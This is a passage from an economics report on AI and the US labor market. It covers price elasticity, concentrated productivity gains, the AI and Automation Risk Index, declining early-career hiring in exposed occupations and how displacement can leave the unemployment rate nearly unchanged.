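The calculation assumes that wages, working hours and quality stay the same, that nothing else shifts demand, and that the elasticity is constant over the whole price change. Its least realistic assumption is that the price falls by the same percentage as labor costs. In many businesses, wages are only about half of costs, so a 20 percent saving on labor lowers the total cost by 10 percent. If the price also falls by 10 percent, an elasticity of 1.5 raises sales by 17 percent, and employment falls by 6 percent. The elasticity would have to be at least about 2.1 to prevent job losses. The result is the same if labor is the only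 cost but owners keep half the saving as profit.

Total employment in the country can hold up even when the elasticity is below 1. At 0.5, customers spend 11 percent less on the product and can spend the money on something else, which creates work elsewhere. But that work may be in another occupation or another town, so for the displaced worker this is no longer gradual augmentation.

Bottlenecks such as slow reviews limit both job losses and job gains. If output per worker rises by 12 percent, the most that Chen and Stratton's estimates allow for software firms, those firms would lose between 5 and 6 percent of jobs at an elasticity of 0.5, instead of 11 percent.

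Nobody has good estimates of these elasticities for most cognitive work. For consumer software, the early signs are discouraging. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that more new apps had appeared in most of them since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of apps had almost no users. People have limited time to spend on their phones. Businesses may have more unmet demand, since many have a long list of programs they want but can't afford, but the marketplace data exclude software that companies write for themselves.

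Employment data are more encouraging. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that AI strongly replaced labor in particular tasks but had only modest effects on total employment, because firms that adopted it became more productive and hired more people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted coding agents, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total staff. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8 percent.

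Studies of firms that adopt AI can overstate how well workers are doing nationally, because they don't count layoffs at rivals that may lose customers when those firms cut prices. Figures for a whole occupation include those layoffs. According to an essay in AI as Normal Technology, Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The essay argues that the slowdown is probably smaller than this, because the method misses engineers who now work for themselves.

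A loss of three points a year is mild in any one year, but over five years it would leave the occupation roughly 14 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Slower hiring alone could cause this, which would hurt people looking for a first job. Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* cites research by Brynjolfsson in which employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations but grew among those who used AI for augmentation.

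For comparison, in the "modest change" scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point, or about 170,000 people in a labor force of about 170 million. Even a gradual path leaves some workers without a job, but ordinary unemployment insurance and retraining could plausibly be enough at this scale. The same model produces much larger losses when AI takes over more cognitive work, so the mild result depends on AI progressing only modestly.

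### Agents that finish whole tasks

The calculation above holds the human part of the work fixed, but AI agents could shrink it. If AI performs one step in the middle of a job, somebody has to prepare its input and check its output. If it performs five steps in a row, one check at the end may be enough. Equitable Growth notes that the standard task-by-task way of studying AI misses such connections between tasks.

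If agents let each worker produce five times as much and the price falls to a fifth, employment more than doubles with an elasticity of 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by 55 percent, compared with 11 percent in the earlier example. The more productive AI makes workers, the more their jobs depend on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. If agents need no human help at all, higher demand no longer protects jobs, because a firm with more orders runs more agents instead of hiring.

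In 2025, developers were some way from that point. Demirer and colleagues separated the work that agents did alone from the work that people did with an agent's help. Most of the increase in commits came from agents that worked alongside a developer, which raised the developer's own commits by about 110 percent. Agents that worked alone added commits equal to about a third of the developer's earlier output, and only 7 percent among the most active quarter of developers. But the data end in December 2025, and the agents have improved since.

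People's part in the work can shrink quickly, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. By April 2026 the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none before the 2025 target. Its reviewers could not keep up, so it gave much of the checking to AI as well. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent.

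Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and follow-up repairs were no more common after AI-written code. These crude measures would miss slower damage, such as a program that no one on staff understands any more. But if the company can safely leave a third of its changes without human review, some of the human bottleneck came from its choice of how much to check, and another company could choose to check less.

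Other employers are less free to replace people with AI. A hospital or a law firm must have someone to answer for a mistake, and clients may insist on a person even where software would do. These rules and preferences could keep people in jobs long after AI can do the work without them. SCSP's task force believes that augmentation can become the main pattern "if the right choices are made" now. That is plausible for jobs in which people and AI each do part of the work, but an employer that keeps people it no longer needs will have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't.

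Freelance work gives early evidence of what happens when AI leaves little for a person to do. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites research on freelancers in which demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for skills that complement it, such as building chatbots, held steady or grew. A paralegal who loses one task to AI still has others, but a translator paid by the page sells only the translation, so a client who can get an acceptable one from a machine has no other work for the translator.

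## Concentrated gains: a few industries and roles capture most of the benefit

In Randall's summary of the Conference Board's concentrated gains scenario, a small group of industries and roles captures most of the productivity benefits of AI. There is a similar split among freelancers, where people who build chatbots have kept or gained work while translators have lost it. In the scenario, however, the people left out may well keep their jobs, and total employment could stay the same.

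The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) emphasizes that workers should worry less about whether AI eliminates jobs overall than about how it changes the market value of their expertise. A bookkeeper could stay employed for another 20 years and still fall behind in pay, because software has made the skill common and employers no longer pay extra for it.

### Sharing the gain from one sector

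Suppose an economy produces $1 trillion a year and employs 10 million people. One sector, such as finance, produces $100 billion of that output with a million workers. AI makes this sector 20 percent more productive, so the same workers produce output worth $120 billion at the old prices. If nothing changes elsewhere, total output rises to $1.02 trillion with the same number of workers. Productivity across the economy therefore rises by 2 percent, which is the sector's share of output (10 percent) times its own productivity gain (20 percent).

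Before AI, the sector paid $60 billion in wages and its owners received the other $40 billion. The table shows what happens if all of the extra $20 billion goes to one group.

| Who gets the $20 billion | Wages in the sector | Owners' income | Customers' savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | $80 billion | $40 billion | 0 |
| Owners | $60 billion | $60 billion | 0 |
| Customers | $60 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |

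If the gain goes to wages, each worker in the sector earns $20,000 more a year and the other nine million workers get nothing. If it goes to profits, the owners' income rises by half, and the labor share in the sector falls from 60 to 50 percent. If firms cut prices by a sixth, customers pay $100 billion for what would have cost $120 billion, and people in every other sector benefit too.

Productivity growth is equally concentrated in all three cases, but how concentrated the benefit is differs. When computers became cheaper to make, much of the gain went to buyers. So a list of the industries where AI raises productivity most is not enough to tell whether this scenario is happening.

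Nobody in the example loses a job, because customers buy all the extra output. Otherwise, concentrated gains could come with displacement.

### Industries and workers

Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, asked 20,275 US workers in the summer of 2026 how much time AI saved them. In information and technology, 74 percent said it saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 54 percent in banking and finance, 50 percent in professional services, 26 percent in health care and social assistance, and 20 percent in hospitality or service jobs.

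The differences between individuals were even larger. Nine percent of workers saved eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. This concentration looks extreme partly because two-thirds of workers saved less than an hour, many of them because they rarely or never used AI. Workers who saved eight or more hours made up a little over a quarter of the remaining third.

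Education matters mainly because it affects who uses AI. Fifty-nine percent of workers with a graduate degree saved at least an hour a week with AI, against 20 percent of high school graduates. But 74 percent of workers with a graduate degree used AI for work at least monthly, compared with 30 percent of high school graduates. Among users, about 80 percent of those with graduate degrees and 67 percent of high school graduates saved that much time. If the same share of high school graduates used AI as workers with graduate degrees, and 67 percent of those users still saved time, the gap would shrink from 39 percentage points to about 10. It might not shrink that far in practice, since many high school graduates do work that AI can't help with.

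Workers made these estimates themselves in an online panel that was not a random sample, although Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population. An hour saved is also not the same as an hour's pay.

The American Job Quality Study, a two-year study by Gallup and the nonprofits Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund, links AI use to job quality. It is also the source of the 28 percent figure for weekly AI use that Chalfant reported. Gallup defines a quality job by fair pay and benefits, a safe and respectful workplace, opportunities for growth, a voice in decisions and a sustainable schedule. By that standard, 41 percent of the more than 17,000 workers in the study's second edition had one. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, writes that employees who use AI report working faster and more creatively and are more likely to already hold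 quality jobs.

Good jobs probably lead to AI use more than the other way round. An employer that offers training and a say in decisions is also likely to pay for software and let people experiment with it. AI then adds to the advantages these workers already had.

Conference Board researchers Rosenbaum and Schweyer (2026) see the same pattern. In *Conference Board: We've just hit a peak at job satisfaction*, they report that men, people with higher incomes and people with access to training are more likely to have had good experiences with AI, and they warn of a workforce split into "haves and have-nots".

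The strongest evidence against concentrated gains comes from the early experiments, in which the weakest workers gained most. Those results are compatible with concentrated gains because the experimenters gave AI to people chosen at random, while in the economy people get it through their employers or their own initiative. *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes survey evidence that adoption depends heavily on a worker's willingness to learn the technology. That would make the gap between workers easier to close than one based on ability.

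Training might help workers save time with AI. Among AI users in the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 83 percent of those with formal employer training saved at least an hour a week, against 67 percent of those without it. Some of the difference may be because employers train the people whose work suits AI best.

Employment figures suggest that graduates don't take all the gains. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, finds that men's employment has grown faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that workers without a bachelor's degree account for much of the gap. But workers in an exposed occupation don't necessarily use AI, so it may have little to do with the gap.

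### Large firms

Large firms have an advantage because much of the cost of reorganizing work does not depend on how many people do it. Suppose new procedures cost $1 million to design and save 5 percent of payroll. A company with a $100 million payroll recovers the cost in about ten weeks, while one with a $2 million payroll needs ten years. A small firm's procedures are simpler and cheaper to change, so the real difference is smaller, but large firms still recover the cost sooner.

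*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey of 1,719 people. Fifty-four percent of respondents at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue said their organization was scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third at smaller ones. The gap is widening for agents, as the share of large organizations scaling them in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 percent.

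Only 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. About 6 percent worked at what McKinsey calls high performers, where AI accounts for at least 5 percent of operating profit and the respondent considers its effect significant. *The companies getting the most from AI* (Estrada, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of these organizations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, up from 55 percent the year before. This fits the idea that new tools bring benefits only after companies reorganize, though well-run companies may be better at both reorganizing and profiting from AI.

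The survey is weaker evidence for concentrated gains than it appears, because it shows that large firms are ahead in using AI but doesn't show that they earn more from it. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that the survey covers 97 countries, not just the United States. The survey also relies on respondents' beliefs about AI's effect on profits, an effect few companies can measure well.

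*PwC's AI performance study* (Atkinson, Koops and Wood, 2026) reports a wider gap. AI-driven revenues and efficiencies were 7.2 times as high at the companies it rates most "AI fit" as at others. PwC sells advice on becoming AI fit, and businesses that were already growing could more easily invest in the strategy, data and staff that earn a high rating.

Eighty percent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, more than twice the share who saw any effect on profit. Some of the gain may go to customers, because when every firm in an industry saves the same amount, competition pushes prices down and no firm's profit rises. Spending on AI also offsets some of the gain, and about 20 percent of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

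Some money may also be moving away from the technology industry. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organizations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. If this continues, software companies could lose sales as customers build their own tools, and the benefits of cheaper software would reach many more industries.

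The same survey suggests companies have so far been more likely to report profits from AI than job cuts. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce over the following year. A year later, only about half that share said it had. But the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39 percent.

### Owners and employees

When a company spends less on wages and more on AI software, income moves from its employees to whoever owns the software. Employees with scarce skills can still get part of the gain, because a rival might otherwise hire them away.

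Most of the recent evidence on this split is opinion rather than measured changes in pay. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll, conducted for the advocacy group, in which 51 percent of US workers expected widespread AI use to benefit only or mostly business owners and executives. Six percent expected most or all of the benefits to go to workers. Researchers at the International Labour Organization and the World Bank also warn that productivity gains may not lead to higher wages, according to THE Journal's *Report Finds AI Will Reshape Work More than Replace It*.

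Lazer and colleagues come closer, because they asked whether employers had raised their demands. Among workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66 percent said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent of those who said only a few people used it. An employee who saves four hours a week and fills them with extra work at the same salary has passed the gain to the employer or its customers. AI may not explain the whole difference, since workplaces that adopt it eagerly may already have been more demanding.

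The most direct test would be the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers. It had been falling in the United States since well before ChatGPT, so a further decline would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Korinek and colleagues use a model to project a drop from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 in their extreme scenario.

Some evidence points the other way. Most companies in McKinsey's survey cannot point to any profit from AI, so it is hard to argue that owners have already taken the gains. Employees may also be receiving some of the gains as better working days, which appear in neither wages nor profits. Rosenbaum and Schweyer found that nearly 40 percent of workers said AI had improved their job satisfaction, and that overall satisfaction, at almost 69 percent, was the highest since The Conference Board began tracking it in 1987. The gains could still be broadly shared,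 which is the best of three cases that Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh outlined in November, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

### Places

Randall reports that 30 of 195 US metropolitan areas accounted for nearly 70 percent of job postings seeking AI skills. Randall does not name the analysis, but the numbers match the Brookings Institution's *Mapping the AI economy* (2025). Brookings compared metro areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption, and sorted 195 of them into six tiers. The 30 areas make up the top two tiers. San Francisco and San Jose are "Superstars", and 28 others, including Dallas and Houston, are "Star Hubs".

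The exact share is 67 percent, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named 'AI Star Hub' in Brookings Report*. That share means little without those areas' share of all jobs, because big cities have a large share of almost every kind of work. The comparison below uses Bay Area figures from the Dallas Innovates article and hub figures from InnovationMap's *Houston named 'star' metro for artificial intelligence in new report*. A ratio of 1 means that an area's share of AI postings matches its share of jobs.

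| Metro areas | Share of metro jobs | Share of AI postings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and San Jose | 2.7% | 13% | 4.8 |
| 28 Star Hubs | 46% | 54% | 1.2 |
| All 30 | 49% | 67% | 1.4 |
| All other metro areas | 51% | 33% | 0.6 |

The Bay Area has nearly five times as many AI postings as its size would suggest, while the other 28 areas have only slightly more than theirs would suggest.

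AI use is spread more evenly than AI hiring. The 79 metro areas that Brookings calls "Nascent Adopters" have 18 percent of metro employment but 11.2 percent of AI job postings, according to BizTimes' *Madison emerging as AI hub, Milwaukee listed as 'nascent adopter'*. Yet their AI use rate was 4.1 percent, almost the same as the national average of 4.2 percent. A bank in Milwaukee, for example, can subscribe to an AI service without hiring anyone who can build one. Adoption has grown a great deal since Brookings collected these figures, so a gap in use may have opened.

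Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* is more pessimistic. It cites research by the economist Aakash Kalyani and colleagues, who estimate that a new technology can take around 50 years to spread fully across the country and that the places where it began keep its most skilled jobs for decades. AI tools may spread faster, but the jobs building them could stay where they are.

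Job postings also can't show which places could lose. Randall reports that the Conference Board's concerns include cities whose main industry AI may disrupt. Employers in a city full of insurance offices might hire few AI specialists and still have thousands of people doing work that AI can do.

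## Uneven disruption: some occupations shrink while others grow

In the uneven disruption scenario, "significant job loss hits certain occupations while others grow," as Randall puts it. Total employment may barely change, so the harm depends mostly on whether people from shrinking occupations can get jobs in growing ones.

Office and administrative support occupations were already shrinking before ChatGPT. They lost over two million jobs between 2016 and 2021, according to The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work*, and financial clerks and secretaries accounted for much of the decline. The Conference Board attributes some of the loss to automation, though the pandemic also disrupted office work in those years.

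### The AI and Automation Risk Index

The Conference Board's *AI and Automation Risk Index* uses O*NET data to describe the tasks, activities, abilities, skills and working context of 734 occupations. It gives each occupation one score for AI's potential to displace workers and another for AI's potential to make them more productive, and uses the two scores to sort the occupations into four groups.

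| | Low potential for displacement | High potential for displacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Low potential for productivity** | Minimal impact | Most at risk of job loss |
| **High potential for productivity** | Large productivity gains | Uncertain |

Two scores are more informative than a single exposure figure, which would give the same rating to a job that AI improves and one it eliminates. But the index can't be used to predict what happens to the "uncertain" occupations, because that depends partly on customer demand.

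The index rated 48 percent of tasks in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as highly exposed, compared with 23 percent in manual trades and production, which reverses an older ranking. Frey and Osborne estimated in 2017 that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, and found routine, lower-wage work the most vulnerable, according to a Chicago Fed presentation. They expected machines to be held back by handling objects, creative thinking and social intelligence. Generative AI has since made more progress with writing and design than with plumbing, so newer estimates show more exposure among well-paid office workers.

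### Why exposure does not predict job loss

In *Understanding the Influence of AI on Employment* (2026), the Conference Board of Canada, which is separate from The Conference Board, says that exposure to AI affects employment only if two conditions are met. Full adoption must bring a worthwhile gain in productivity, and employers must decide that the gain justifies the cost and trouble.

Suppose AI could help with half of an occupation's working hours and halve the time that work takes. It would save a quarter of all hours if every employer adopted it, or 10 percent if employers of 40 percent of the workers did. Although the occupation is 50 percent exposed to AI, it would then lose at most 10 percent of its jobs, and fewer if lower prices brought in more customers.

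Hampole and colleagues found that higher average exposure to AI reduces demand for an occupation, but by less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. A paralegal who hands two of ten equally long tasks to AI can spend more time on the other eight. If AI instead does a fifth of every task, the firm saves the same amount of time but has no obvious task to move the paralegal to.

Earlier predictions from this kind of analysis have a poor record. In a March 2026 study for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Massenkoff and McCrory cite a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily.

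Massenkoff and McCrory try to do better by measuring what people use AI for. Their "observed exposure" counts a task only if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and the task appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a worker gets half. They then average across the job's tasks, weighting each by the time it takes. For example, if AI automates tasks that fill 10 hours of a 40-hour week, assists with tasks that fill another 20 and plays no part in the last 10, observed exposure is (10 + 20/2) / 40, or 50 percent.

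Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but actual use of Claude covers only 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry workers are at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, have no observed exposure.

Observed exposure also agrees slightly better with official projections than the theoretical measure does. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects 0.6 points less employment growth from 2024 to 2034. For programmers, this works out to 4.5 points less growth than for an occupation with no exposure. The theoretical measure has no such relationship with the projections. This is modest support for the observed measure, because the projections are only forecasts, and past ones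 have been little more accurate than extending existing trends.

The measure is also limited because it covers only one company's products. Bick and colleagues found that different companies' records give quite different pictures of who uses AI and for what.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence for uneven disruption concerns people in their early twenties. Randall says the Conference Board's report cites several studies that link AI exposure to lower employment for early-career workers. The best known, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), ranks occupations by exposure and uses records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age, starting before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

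In the first version of the study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, according to ADP Research. The better-known figure is a 13 percent decline relative to less exposed occupations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that this estimate controls for shocks to individual firms. In effect, it compares young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same company, so equal cuts across all of a company's departments do not affect the result.

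The gap has grown since then. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, February 2026) reports that it reached about 16 percent by October 2025, with the same kind of controls. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) puts it at 19 percent as of June 2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier. The August paper uses a different measure, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 13 percent.

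The 19 percent figure is a gap between the more and less exposed occupations, not a fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers in the more exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end. If their number had grown as it did in the less exposed occupations, there would have been 110, and 89 is 19 percent below 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

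Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide displacement. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to complement their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the difference between ages comes from the kind of knowledge workers have. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI can reproduce, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. For example, a new accountant knows the rules for reporting revenue, but an experienced one can also tell when a client's explanation for a late invoice is implausible.

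The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the payroll figures monthly. Its October 2026 release shows that employment has fallen sharply among the youngest software developers and customer service representatives, while older workers in both occupations have gained jobs. Among home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, the youngest group has grown fastest. This resembles the scenario, except that the declines depend on age as well as occupation.

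Exposure to AI can explain only part of the fall in young women's employment. In the year to the October release, their employment fell 5.4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but it also fell 3.6 percent in the least exposed fifth. Young men's employment fell 3.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and rose 1.1 percent in the least exposed.

These losses hardly affect national totals, because workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4 percent of the jobs in the payroll sample in November 2022. If half of them worked in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall would equal 0.7 percent of all jobs, which growth in other occupations could easily offset.

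The losses also do not show up clearly in unemployment. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, and the rate for young people in exposed occupations was flat. But government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked and cannot find a programming job does not raise the unemployment rate for programmers.

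Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. About 2 percent of them started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a drop that was only barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 saw no such drop. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have gone back to school, taken other work or stayed in their old jobs.

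*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from government survey data. In the occupations it examines, total employment was stable over three years, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent. Unemployment among young workers did not rise, which suggests that fewer were entering these occupations. Among young workers without a degree, the decline came mainly from fewer people without jobs moving into these occupations, while existing workers were no more likely to leave.

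### How much of this is due to AI

Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation for the drop in junior hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage companies from expanding. Many technology companies had also overhired during the pandemic. Either the higher rates or the overhiring could have reduced junior hiring even without AI.

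In their February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied to the first argument. The occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. Young workers in exposed jobs also lost ground whether or not their occupations were sensitive to interest rates. However, the interest rate data are less detailed than the exposure data and do not separate young workers from old, so they would not show it if a company short of money kept its senior programmers but canceled its graduate program.

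Brynjolfsson and colleagues dispute the overhiring explanation because young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others by November 2022, and later fell below it. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology companies and computer occupations.

Their own results still give reasons for doubt. With controls for each firm's overall employment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. That timing is consistent with AI as a cause, since few employers could have reorganized their hiring around ChatGPT within weeks of its release, but it also means that something else caused at least part of the earlier decline. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. In the latest version, the estimates with firm controls are still in the same direction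 but depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) offers the most useful check because it uses public data and compares the present with earlier downturns. In 21 states, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell about 13 percent in exposed industries between 2022 and the end of 2025, but rose about 9 percent in other industries. Weak demand in the exposed industries could explain some of that difference, so Meng and Chen subtract the equivalent difference for people aged 35 to 44, whose employment rose about 2 percent in exposed industries and, by implication, about 7 percent elsewhere. After this adjustment, young workers' employment in exposed industries is about 16 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

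The same calculation gives about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and about 18 percent for 2008–09. Generative AI did not exist then, so such a gap can arise without it. Employers who want to spend less may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss people they have already trained.

Unlike the earlier episodes, the recent one happened without a recession, and employment among older workers in exposed industries roughly held steady instead of falling. Meng and Chen find that the recent gap is larger than is typical outside downturns, which makes it harder to dismiss as ordinary variation. But in their second data source, a government survey of households, the gap is about 12 percent with one method and only 2 percent, indistinguishable from zero, with another.

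Other research is divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found highly exposed firms slowed hiring, especially for junior positions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) lists two American studies. In one, Johnston and Makridis found that exposure was associated with higher employment across whole sectors through 2024. In the other, Tucker, of the Census Bureau, found less early-career hiring in exposed industries after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trends may have begun earlier.

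These results can all be true, because a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners. Studies that observe which employers adopted AI are harder to reconcile. According to Meng and Chen, one found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI, while another found no early-career decline linked to adoption in Denmark. A third found that companies using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

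Young people are probably finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, since payroll records, government data and household surveys mostly agree on this. AI has probably contributed since 2024, because the declines are largest where people use it to automate work and have continued long after interest rates peaked. The size of its contribution is unknown, and the 19 percent gap is not an estimate of it.

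### Moving to a growing occupation

If established workers also begin to lose jobs, the main question becomes where they can find work. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that over the next decade automation could reduce demand for labor by the equivalent of about 36 million US jobs, while growth elsewhere could create demand for more than 40 million. Much of the change would happen within occupations, but about 11 million workers, or 7 percent of current employees, might need to change occupations. That estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much it reduces their need for workers.

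These numbers come from a model, and they cover all automation, not just AI.

Ramírez and colleagues sort the possible moves into "direct", "winding" and "unpaved" pathways. A direct pathway leads to a growing occupation with little retraining and no loss of pay. A winding one requires more new skills or a pay cut, and an unpaved one involves large skill gaps, lower wages or additional credentials. One in seven of the 11 million workers, or about 1.6 million, would have a direct pathway. Almost half, or around five million, may face an unpaved one, which leaves roughly four million with a winding one.

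About 60 percent of the growing employment could be in the best-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in health care, construction and management. More than 70 percent of the declining employment could be in the worst-paid two-fifths, mainly in office support, retail and transportation. Workers may have difficulty moving from the declining jobs to the growing ones, because better-paid jobs tend to require more skills and may also be in another city.

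Exposure scores give a quite different picture of who loses. The 48 percent figure for STEM points to engineers and programmers, and Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed workers earned 47 percent more than the unexposed. McKinsey's shrinking occupations, by contrast, are mostly low-paid, partly because its model includes other kinds of automation and changes in demand. For example, a chatbot can't stock shelves, but other machines might, and fewer shops may be needed.

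Both approaches suggest that office and administrative work is at risk. Language models could in theory speed up 90 percent of its tasks, and customer service and data entry are among the occupations with the highest observed exposure. McKinsey expects the category to shrink, and it had already lost two million jobs before generative AI arrived. If disruption is uneven, clerical workers seem more likely than engineers to suffer most.

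### What displaced workers lose

Workers who lose a job may earn less even after they find another. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the economists Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed workers in Pennsylvania who had been with their employers for at least six years and then left distressed firms. Over the long term, these workers lost an average of 25 percent of their earnings a year, and the losses were substantial even for those who found work at similar firms. A new employer won't pay for knowledge that was useful only to the old one, such as how its systems work or whom to call when they fail.

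When an occupation shrinks, layoffs do less damage to each displaced worker if the rest of the economy is healthy than if it is in a slump. Davis and von Wachter estimated in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs gave up, over the following decades, the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone who earned $60,000, those losses would be $84,000 and $168,000.

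Both studies cover people with established jobs, mostly in periods when factory closures were a common cause of job loss. Workers displaced by AI may do better if their skills are more general, or worse if AI has reduced the value of those skills everywhere. For example, a translator whose agency closes because of AI will find that other agencies need fewer translators too.

### How disruption can stay hidden

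Millions of people can go through this without much effect on the unemployment rate. The number of people it adds to unemployment at any moment is

added unemployment = displacements per year × average search time in years.

If two million workers have to change jobs over four years, 500,000 are displaced each year. If each spends six months looking for work, the people searching at any moment are the 250,000 displaced in the past six months. In a labor force of about 170 million, that raises the unemployment rate by 0.15 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly movements.

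The table applies the same formula to McKinsey's estimates, assuming that the moves are spread evenly over ten years and that everyone who moves spends time unemployed.

| Workers who must move | Displacements per year | Average search | Added unemployed | Added unemployment rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million over 4 years | 500,000 | 6 months | 250,000 | 0.15 |
| 11 million over 10 years | 1.1 million | 6 months | 550,000 | 0.32 |
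| 16 million over 10 years | 1.6 million | 6 months | 800,000 | 0.47 |
| 11 million over 10 years | 1.1 million | 12 months | 1.1 million | 0.65 |

Even 16 million moves would add less than half a point to the unemployment rate if people found work within six months. The formula assumes that the search time stays the same however many people are looking. But if many displaced clerks applied for the same few openings, they would take longer to find work, and doubling the search time doubles the added unemployment. On the other hand, people who retire early or give up looking are not counted as unemployed, so their leaving lowers the rate even though they haven't found work.

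The effect would be easier to see in the most exposed occupations, but still too small to detect. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method would detect a rise of about one percentage point in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to unexposed ones. A quarter of the labor force is about 42.5 million people, so if all 250,000 of the added unemployed came from that group, its unemployment rate would rise by 0.6 points. With six-month job searches, a one-point rise would take about 850,000 displacements a year, or 3.4 million over four years. The lack of a visible rise in unemployment is therefore good evidence against a collapse in white-collar work, but it is compatible with a few million people losing their jobs to AI.

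The unemployment rate also doesn't measure what people earn once they are back at work. If the two million workers in the example had each earned $60,000 a year and lost a quarter of it, as the long-serving Pennsylvania workers did, each would be $15,000 a year worse off. Together they would lose $30 billion a year, even after they had all found jobs and the unemployment rate had returned to its starting level.

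## Massive displacement: job losses on the scale of the worst US downturns

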